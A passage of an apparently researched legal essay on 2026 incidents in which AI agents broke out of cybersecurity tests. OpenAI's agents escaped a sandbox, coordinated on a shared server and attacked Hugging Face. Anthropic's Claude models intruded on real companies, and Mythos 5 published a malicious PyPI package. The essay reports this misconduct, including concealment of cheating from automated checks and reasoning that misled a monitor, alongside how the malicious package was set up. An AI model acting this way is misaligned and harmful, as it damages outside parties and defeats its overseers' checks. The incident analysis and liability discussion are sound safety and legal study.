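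*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell et al., 2025) offers a more general framework, which divides the causes of an incident into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as a prompt injection) and cognitive factors (such as a misunderstood request). This incident involved all three. OpenAI's training rewarded cheating, the test combined impossible tasks with a shared server, and the agents were wrong about how they would be scored. OpenAI was responsible for the training and the set-up. It could also have prevented the agents' mistake by telling them how it would score them, although that might have made cheating easier.

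The framework also lists what investigators need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. METR received most of the activity logs and the contents of the shared server. It had the least access to the research model itself, which someone would examine to confirm OpenAI's account of the training.

### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen it

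OpenAI had several warnings before the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents in training began leaving one another messages on the shared server on 12 May. On 26 May, agents used the server to reach the internet, and others used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

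On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server, and staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI then took the server offline, rebuilt it and fixed the weakness the agents had used. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight.

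According to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026), Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions in September and called it reckless to keep testing after detecting the behaviour. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance when they rebuilt the server.

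As with the mistaken refund, whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes it. Hardly anybody could have foreseen 700 agents organising themselves to attack a company in search of a scorer that did not exist, and OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation. But if the court describes the harm as agents escaping from a hacking test and using other people's accounts, most of it had already happened at OpenAI. The broader description seems better, because the exact mechanism need not be foreseeable.

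There was a further warning in the ExploitGym test, whose instructions ruled out other routes to the flag, presumably because somebody expected agents to try them. Its creators had also estimated how many tasks were impossible, and their estimate meant that thousands of OpenAI's agents would have no permitted way to succeed. The 22 per cent of tasks that went unsolved made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. Another warning had come in May, when METR published 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from sandboxes, as The Decoder notes. OpenAI had contributed to that study.

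OpenAI's better defence is that it took reasonable precautions. It paused some tests, rebuilt the server and reported the flaw to the server software's maker. The agents then escaped through a different flaw that nobody had known about. But OpenAI had for some time used AI to monitor the reasoning of its internal coding agents without properly extending this to research tests. It now says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with a kind of tool it already had. On the published facts, a claimant would have a strong case that OpenAI was careless.

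In a negligence claim, it would not help OpenAI much that the warnings reached different teams. Proving criminal recklessness would be harder, because a prosecutor would normally need to identify someone who was aware of the risk. The people who let the June test continue knew about the message board, but may not have known that agents had used Hugging Face accounts in May.

### The Senate hearing

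ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that by September senators from both parties were demanding information from OpenAI. A Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, which Hawley said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to attend. Painter testified that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to cheat, and that the agents had spent days trying to hide this, although according to METR's report they were nearly always hiding it from automated checks and rarely from people.

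Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that autonomous systems fit poorly with criminal laws that depend on human intent. He thought existing negligence and product liability law might apply, but asked Congress to consider strict liability for AI agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Hugging Face would probably still have to prove carelessness under that rule, because it suffered no physical harm and a website for sharing AI models may not count as critical infrastructure. Hawley suggested a broader rule, "if you break it, you pay for it", which would cover Hugging Face's losses whatever the agents' motive. A campaign group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law the day before the hearing.

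Hawley's rule could make incidents harder to discover, because a company that has to pay for all the damage would have more reason to keep quiet. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim raised the related concern that many incidents may never become public. Congress could reduce this risk by also requiring companies to report such incidents and preserve the transcripts, with a penalty for not reporting that exceeds the cost of the damage.

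## Anthropic's four intrusions and its change of explanation

When OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own hacking exercises for similar cases. It found that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, and in August it found a fourth intrusion. Within six weeks the company published two different explanations of the same acts.

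Anthropic first described the intrusions as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). The harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so they mistook real companies for parts of the exercise. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) concluded that the models were also misaligned, because they read the evidence in ways that let them carry on and were willing to cause harm for the sake of a test.

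### The four intrusions

All four intrusions happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic's prompts described a simulation with no internet access and did not specify which systems a model could attack. The models could in fact reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. They ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's products. Each model worked alone, and none had to break out of a sandbox, whereas OpenAI's agents did.

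| Model | Why it went beyond the exercise | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its computing budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and user records, and in one run deleted an account | In that run, the company's server stopped responding |
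| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Mythos 5 | It planned to plant malware where the fictional company's staff would install it | Published malware that ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

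The Mythos 5 case worried Anthropic most. A document in the exercise told the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address, so it searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. That failed, but it eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One of them leaked its credentials during this check, and Mythos 5 used them.

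Early in the run, Mythos 5 noted that the protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". It then wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay". But it decided it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections and because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

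Anthropic published its first account a week after it began looking. The account relied mainly on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described outside systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic thought the models had reached this view "arguably reasonably". It also expressed "cautious optimism" because its newest model, the research model, had stopped by itself.

The July account already included the most damaging facts about Mythos 5, including the words "NOT okay", but Anthropic then accepted the model's reasoning as a statement of belief and only later began testing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, took a halfway position. It named both alignment problems but also stressed that the set-up had encouraged the models' mistake. In September the company said it regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what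 Claude said it believed".

Testing also undercut the optimism about the research model. Anthropic restarted it many times from the point where it had recognised a real company, and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5 per cent of these replays. Anthropic does not know how many more would have stopped if the replays had run longer. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, about half the replays would have stopped within 120 actions. But if a model that has carried on once is likely to do so again, many might never have stopped.

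The July search was also incomplete. It covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that turned out to involve internet access, which staff found while preparing material for METR. That set included the Opus 4.6 intrusion from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious. However, using Claude meant that the reviewer was closely related to the models under investigation. METR's work at OpenAI had the same weakness.

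### Reading the reasoning

The simplest method is to read what the model wrote before each action. In Mythos 5's run, 72 per cent of the reasoning passages described the computer's latest output as part of a simulation, and 27 per cent did not address whether it was simulated. Only three passages, about 1 per cent, clearly treated an output as a sign of the real internet.

Anthropic then showed the same outputs, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. So the model could recognise the evidence but hardly ever did during the run. The gap was smaller for the research model, whose copies judged 66 per cent of the evidence real, against 31 per cent in the original run, but that figure covers only the period when the model was actively testing whether the internet was real.

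The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos 5, because the copies had not read the prompt, which gave the original good reason to expect a simulation at first. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new output was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven outputs the odds would be 99 to 128, making the real internet the better guess. This assumes that the outputs are independent, which isn't quite right, since a thorough simulation would fake all of them together. But Mythos 5 saw far more than seven outputs, including a checkout page from the payment company Stripe, and it never ran a systematic test. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

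Written reasoning can be incomplete, and it can also persuade whoever reads it. Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged about 1 per cent of the actions. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. The same reasoning had misled Anthropic's staff in July.

### Asking the model

Investigators can also pause a transcript, insert a question and see what the model answers. Anthropic did this at many points in the Mythos 5 run, asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model chose its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. The figure jumped to about 40 per cent after the software replaced the long transcript with a summary, as it does when a transcript outgrows the model's memory. A summary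 would hardly change a settled belief, so the answers seem to have depended heavily on the text the model had just been working with.

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers, but in 27 per cent when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. When the model admitted some risk, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases the model withdrew the admission and claimed certainty that everything was simulated. It stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When challenged, it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent.

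Opus 4.7, by contrast, agreed in 89 per cent of answers that its target was a real company, and in 75 per cent it claimed to have permission to attack. But when Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not extend that far.

These concessions are weaker evidence than they look. The research model also admitted bias in every answer, at least in part, but the question had already described how the model explained away signs of reality. A model that tends to agree with its questioner would give the same answer. Anthropic found that the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question, and that "What's going on?" often produced a different account from a direct question about the internet. Investigators can use such answers to decide what to check, but should not treat them as confessions,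 and the same applies to Rathbun's comments about its deployer.

### Re-running the transcript with different evidence

Resampling tests what caused a harmful action without relying on the model's self-reports. The investigator picks a point in the transcript, changes something in the text before it, runs the model again many times and counts how often it still takes the harmful action. If a change reduces the count, the original text was probably part of the cause. In longer replays, another Claude model simulates the computer's responses, so nothing reaches the real internet.

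Anthropic's main results for Mythos 5 were these:

| Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Technical signs that the system is real, added just before the model commits to its plan | It wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11, but went outside the exercise about as often as before (roughly 45 per cent) |
| One line stating that the host is live on the public internet and not a replica | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it |
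| A reminder that only systems named in the task are in scope, as the latest message | It stopped in 90 per cent of replays |
| The same reminder one, two or three turns earlier | It stopped in 55, 45 and 40 per cent |
| No reminder | It never stopped |

One replay contained the remark that the site looked like the real package index or a very complete simulation, followed by "proceeding regardless".

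Anthropic calls the reminder's fading effect "momentum", meaning that a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. It saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. A single rule at the top of the prompt might therefore have little effect by the thousandth action, although Anthropic did not test a gap that long.

The method gave a clearer answer for Opus 4.7, which acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of unedited replays. A registration record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference, because the model already accepted that the company was real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the figure to 23 per cent, nearly all of it browsing and reading, and a firmer note in a user message reduced it to zero. The attack seems to have depended on the assumption that the company had agreed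 to take part, which the model almost never questioned without prompting.

Resampling has limits. An edited transcript may be unusual input for the model, and the invented responses may be unrealistic. A replay also begins after the model has done much of what the investigator wants to explain, so the model may continue partly to stay consistent with its earlier actions. AI graders did most of the counting. Anthropic trusts comparisons between two versions of a replay more than any single percentage. It says it still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more practice interpreting them. That preference is hard to reconcile with the July mistake, which came from trusting the written reasoning.

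### Whether a false belief explains the attack

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, as in Anthropic's first explanation, evidence against that belief should have made it attack less. The technical signs made it write far more often that the system might be real, but the attacks did not clearly decrease. So the false belief does not seem to explain the attack by itself.

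This argument assumes that the signs changed what the model believed and not just what it mentioned. In a related test, Anthropic asked the model after each replay whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The model said they might 17 per cent of the time after seeing the signs and 10 per cent of the time without them, and the margins of error overlap. Its belief may therefore have hardly changed, in which case there was little reason to expect fewer attacks.

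Mythos 5 abandoned its original plan every time the single unambiguous line was present. A model that did not care whether it harmed real people would have ignored that line too. The next table shows what each of four explanations predicts.

| Explanation | After technical signs of reality | After an unambiguous statement |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Fewer attacks as the evidence grows | No attacks |
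| Indifference to real harm | No change | No change |
| Biased reading of the evidence | No change while the signs can be explained away | No attacks |
| Recklessness: it stops only when certain | No change | No attacks |

The results fit the last two rows best, but this experiment cannot separate them. A model that interprets the evidence with a bias and a model that accepts a high risk would both continue after a suspicious certificate and stop after an explicit statement. To tell them apart, researchers could state a probability in the transcript, such as a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance that the host is real. A model that is only biased should stop at a fairly low probability, because it would have no evidence to misinterpret, while a reckless one would continue until the probability was close to 100 per cent.

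The closest thing to an outside check comes from a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. In the worst, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

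Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted that run just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary it was working from, adding as many as 16 details that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four details added, Mythos 5 more often than not agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm someone real. With 16, it still attacked in every replay. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in three of 25 replays.

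This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, in which one plain statement was enough. The position of the text may explain the difference, because Anthropic put its line in the latest output, while AISI edited a summary of earlier work. That would match the fading effect of the reminder. AISI's result is stronger evidence of recklessness, since the model continued when it would have called the attack harmful if asked.

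Järviniemi and colleagues also found strong signs of bias. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models used, such as concluding that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, which many human programmers also keep. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model in the comparison, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the models had merely been confused, they would presumably have made some errors in the other direction. Anthropic's two labels, biased reasoning and recklessness, therefore seem fair, although nobody has shown how much each contributed.

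### Reading the model's internal activity

Anthropic also examined the numbers Mythos 5 computed as it worked. These might reveal a doubt that the model never wrote down. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, translates the numbers into a paragraph of text. Another, the template lens, measures how closely they resemble the numbers that normally come before a given word.

In 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated. For 44 of these (19 per cent), the first tool produced text indicating that the surroundings were real. The second tool detected activity associated with words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2 per cent in comparable text. Anthropic also applied the first tool to 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless, and found repeated signs of rationalisation in 103 (4 per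 cent), with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing".

Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. The first tool can produce made-up claims, and the 19 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would report a real internet when the model was looking at a fake one. The model was also openly arguing that it should continue, so "building a justification" may simply describe the text. A court would have more reason for caution, because the tools are new and a defendant would find it hard to challenge text that one neural network had produced about another.

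### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic searched the training records for where the biased reasoning might have come from and found no single root cause. An AI classifier flagged mild forms of such reasoning in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training attempts early in reinforcement learning and 2.0 per cent late in it. The figure should have risen if training had been steadily rewarding such reasoning.

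In a rarer pattern that looked more like the incident, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying that the website or application was fake. This happened in about 0.025 per cent of its training attempts. It once paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox "anyway". Most of these attempts came from computer tasks in which a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable, much like the exercises in which the intrusions occurred. Those websites were in fact fake. Anthropic suspects that its models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

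Anthropic built some impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. Staff worried that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version's safety results were slightly worse but within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it. The company is now "reasonably confident" that removing the tasks was a mistake.

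A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it on a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. This shows that more of this training could have reduced the bias, but it doesn't show that it would have prevented the PyPI attack. The second of the two original versions, unlike the first, was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions, and it is possible that this made it less likely to ask whether a target was real.

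Flawed training tasks may have contributed as well. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them as exploitable, broken or wrongly configured. Its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about such tasks as false alarms. To test the effect of flawed tasks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on. In a simplified replica of the Hugging Face attack, that model attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the company's ordinary models attacked. Cheating in training can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did so in Mythos 5.

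### Tests on newer models

Anthropic and AISI both tested later models in simulated exercises:

| Model, oldest first | Severely harmful act (Anthropic) | Attempt to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

The figures in Anthropic's first column are much higher than AISI's, partly because Anthropic counts acts such as faking an identity and partly because its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. The older Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did, in 70 per cent of runs. Other companies' models also misbehave. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of AISI's scenarios, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite real incidents involving models from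 Google and Meta.

The improvement after Mythos 5 may be smaller than it looks. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models did serious harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. AISI found that newer Claude models more often suspected a test of their alignment, and may have behaved better for that reason. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2 per cent of its runs. A model may therefore behave worse or better in a simulation than in the real world, and neither organisation can say by how much. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said that it was in a simulation. This is sensible, because in one incident a model said so and was wrong.

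### The environment, Irregular, the prompt and the model

None of the four intrusions could have happened without the open internet connection, however badly the models reasoned. Either company could have tested the connection before the exercises or watched the logs during them. Irregular built the environment and chose a fictional name that matched a real company's web address. But Anthropic has not said which side caused the misunderstanding, and only the companies' contract and correspondence could show what each had promised to check. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but this was a way of running an engineering review, not an admission of liability.

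Anthropic's prompt made things worse by stating something false. The company now asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), to state what a model may attack, and to confirm that each exercise has a solution. The changes are sensible, but OpenAI's agents went beyond explicit limits, and Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder after three turns.

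A working way to give up might have helped more. When Anthropic gave the research model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had such a command and tried to stop eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept it from stopping. Its intrusion is the closest to a purely operational failure, although the model also hardly considered whether it was attacking strangers.

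To estimate how much the model itself contributed, an investigator can keep the environment and prompt the same and swap the model. Anthropic did this for a single turn, at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of replays and Opus 5 in all of them. The misconfigured exercise therefore did not make the PyPI attack inevitable. On the research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost always went ahead.

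The importance of each cause differs between the intrusions, so it is misleading to label all four operational failure or all four misalignment. The faulty exit command matters most for Opus 4.6, the missing limits for Opus 4.7, and the model's learned habits for Mythos 5. The research model falls in between, since it took more care than Mythos 5 to find out where it was and would readily have given up.

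The change of explanation hardly affects whom the victims would blame. Anthropic wrote the prompts, trained the models and switched off the filters, and Irregular shares responsibility only for the environment. But it does affect which decisions a claimant would examine. Under the July explanation, the careless act was failing to check a network connection. Under the September one, choosing the more usable version of Mythos 5 may also have been careless, and that choice affected customers as well as test runs. How much this would help in court depends on the law the claimant can use.

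As in the OpenAI case, the general kind of harm was foreseeable, although the exact sequence was hard to predict. Anthropic had already published milder examples of both problems. Claude Fable 5 had called price fixing unethical, then talked itself into doing it in a business simulation, and Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running programs for users' credentials. Anthropic could still say that it did not foresee the exact sequence, because its tests before release had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

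### Who has checked Anthropic's findings

Anthropic investigated its own models, chose the experiments and holds nearly all the evidence. It also had an interest in both explanations, since the July one protected the reputation of the models it sells and the September one supported its public argument for slowing the development of advanced AI. Still, the September findings include details a company would normally prefer to hide, such as the decision about the training tasks, and Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could test its analysis.

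Some evidence was public from the start. Hakan (2026), a journalist who covered the incident, reports in the newsletter *Edition 14* that an outsider called Boyd identified the package Mythos 5 had uploaded as "mlflow-ui", apparently by early August. Public traces like this can confirm that the attack happened, but not why the model did it.

AISI's work is the best outside support for the finding of misalignment, though it isn't fully independent. Its researchers worked closely with Anthropic and were also examining an incident in their own institute's tests. They had no access to the training records, so the account of the training depends on Anthropic's own statements.

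METR agreed to investigate all four intrusions, under an agreement that initially ran for eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. METR had apparently published no findings from that investigation by early December 2026. In October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but the reviewers worked solely from the Risk Report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The same month, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) links this access to questions about independent oversight.

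In July Anthropic said the planned review would include running the relevant models as well as reading all the transcripts. OpenAI had not allowed METR to run its research model. If Anthropic keeps to that plan, METR could repeat the replays with its own edits, including ones that state the probability that a target is real, without relying on Anthropic's choice of evidence.

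## The suit against OpenAI and California's bar on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants in civil suits from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. A bill called AB 316 added the rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46. On 29 September 2026, a legal non-profit relied on it in a suit against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The suit accuses OpenAI of breaking a computer crime law that covers only those who act knowingly. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the attack while it was happening, so that claim may fail even though OpenAI can't blame its agents.

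### The one argument that AB 316 removes

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has three clauses. Clause (a) defines AI as a system that varies in its autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs. This definition covers language models and the learning programs in the pricing experiments. It probably excludes B2C2's trading program, which only applied rules that Boonen had written.

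Clause (b) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It covers civil suits, not prosecutions.

Clause (c) limits the bar by letting a defendant raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and offer evidence that another person or entity was at fault. The wording is slightly odd, because an affirmative defence is normally something new that the defendant has to prove, such as the plaintiff's consent, whereas in a negligence claim the plaintiff has to prove causation and foreseeability. The clause probably means that a defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability.

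In the refund example, suppose the shop sued the customer-service company in California for carelessness:

| The company's argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The agent chose to pay 10,000 dollars by itself, so the company is not responsible | No, under clause (b) |
| A fraudster's hidden text caused the payment | Yes, as evidence on causation and another person's fault |
| The developer's model already made this error before the company trained it further | Yes, as evidence of another entity's fault |
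| No reasonable company would have expected an agent to learn that large refunds close complaints | Yes, as evidence on foreseeability |

The first and last arguments rest on almost the same evidence. For either one, the company would show the transcripts and call an engineer to testify that nobody had written or asked for the behaviour. The arguments differ only in the conclusion the company draws. Judges will have to decide when a lawyer who emphasises an agent's independence has moved from one argument to the other, and AB 316 gives them no test for deciding.

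The version of the bill that the legislature's committees analysed in May and June 2025 did not contain clause (c). At that stage, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill might exclude evidence "relevant to causation, foreseeability of harm, and the comparative fault of other parties", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The final text protects evidence on all three, so the opponents seem to have got what they wanted on this point.

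The change also means that the earlier analyses may misstate the law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes another committee's view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, but clause (c) still allows that argument.

### A defence that nobody was winning with

Both committees thought the defence was already weak. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it a "theoretical defense" that did not appear to have been used in California. They cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its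 own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

Supporters mostly argued that the bill would save time. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of its sponsors, said that courts had needed 25 years to apply ordinary product liability to Amazon's marketplace, and that a typical California appeal alone takes about a year and a half. Another supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, wanted a broader liability law and acknowledged that this bill would not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their case.

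The bill takes away one defense, but a plaintiff who has to prove carelessness still has to prove it. TechNet's prediction that the bill would in effect create strict liability was therefore never very plausible. Chamber of Progress, another trade group, had a better point when it said that the bill "skips straight to the end", because the legislature told defendants what they may not argue without deciding when an AI company should be liable.

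The bar may matter most in disputes about causation. A careless defendant can sometimes escape liability if an independent and unforeseeable act, such as a stranger's crime, came between the carelessness and the harm. A company whose AI agent did something bizarre might compare the agent to that stranger. AB 316 prevents the company from making that comparison with its own AI, but the company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The Assembly committee expected such cases, in which the AI's action would be neither what its owner wanted nor traceable to a human design choice. In ordinary cases, where somebody set no limit or skipped a test, courts would very probably have reached the same result without the bill.

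### Who sued OpenAI, and for what

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit founded by the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that Hugging Face is not a party, that LASST is not asking for damages, and that the suit appears to be the first public one that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for its rogue systems.

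The computer crime law, section 502 of California's Penal Code, allows victims as well as prosecutors to bring cases, but victims can sue only if they own or lease the computers or data concerned. LASST owned none of Hugging Face's computers or data, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful" business practices and therefore lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another law.

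A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in a case between the California Medical Association and the insurer Aetna, provided the organisation spent the resources on its existing mission and not on preparing to sue. OpenAI will presumably ask how much of LASST's work was preparation for the lawsuit.

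That indirect loss could also make it harder to apply AB 316, which covers cases where AI has allegedly caused harm "to the plaintiff". The agents harmed Hugging Face, and LASST's harm is the cost of reacting to that. OpenAI could argue that the legislature meant more direct harm.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) lists three accusations under section 502: that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused access to them, that it took or used data, and that it introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for harmful code. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST supports these accusations by citing OpenAI's decisions to switch off its safeguards and to give agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

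LASST also claims that OpenAI's practices were unfair because other organisations bear the cost of its unsafe decisions. Under Californian law, a business practice can be unfair without breaking any other statute, and the plaintiff generally does not have to prove what the business knew. This claim could therefore survive even if the section 502 claim fails. However, courts disagree about what "unfair" means, and a judge would have wide discretion.

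LASST wants an injunction. One part would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. If OpenAI is right that it didn't know about the July attack, it could fully obey that order and still have the same accident again. The parts aimed at unfair practices might do more, since Lotz reports that Whitmer hopes to change how OpenAI and the rest of the industry develop their models.

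OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The court had apparently not ruled on it by early December 2026.

### Whose knowledge would count

According to Lotz, LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST therefore alleges the knowledge that section 502 requires in two different ways.

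The first has excellent evidence but very little legal support. Some of the agents acknowledged in writing that Hugging Face was outside their task, but an AI's knowledge does not count as its company's knowledge. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense.

AB 316 doesn't change this, because it takes an argument away from the defendant without attributing anything to them. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny, LASST's complaint alleges that OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer "and it is thus responsible". But holding both roles doesn't by itself make OpenAI responsible. When OpenAI says that no employee knew, it is denying something that LASST has to prove, not pleading that its AI acted autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that plaintiffs are "still required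 to establish all the elements of their causes of action".

In civil claims under section 502, California law treats a child's hacking as the conduct of the parent who has custody. The legislature could have written a similar rule attributing AI agents' conduct to their deployers, but did not. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called AI systems "tools used by human beings", which fits badly with the idea that they know things on a company's behalf. The committee also asked how claims that require intent, such as fraud, would apply when an AI causes the harm, but did not answer the question.

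LASST's best reply is that this rewards companies for delegating. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale law professors whom the committee cites, describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They argue that the law should hold the people behind such programs to objective standards, for instance by presuming that they intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences. A legislature could sensibly adopt that rule, but a court would find it harder to read it into a statute that says "knowingly".

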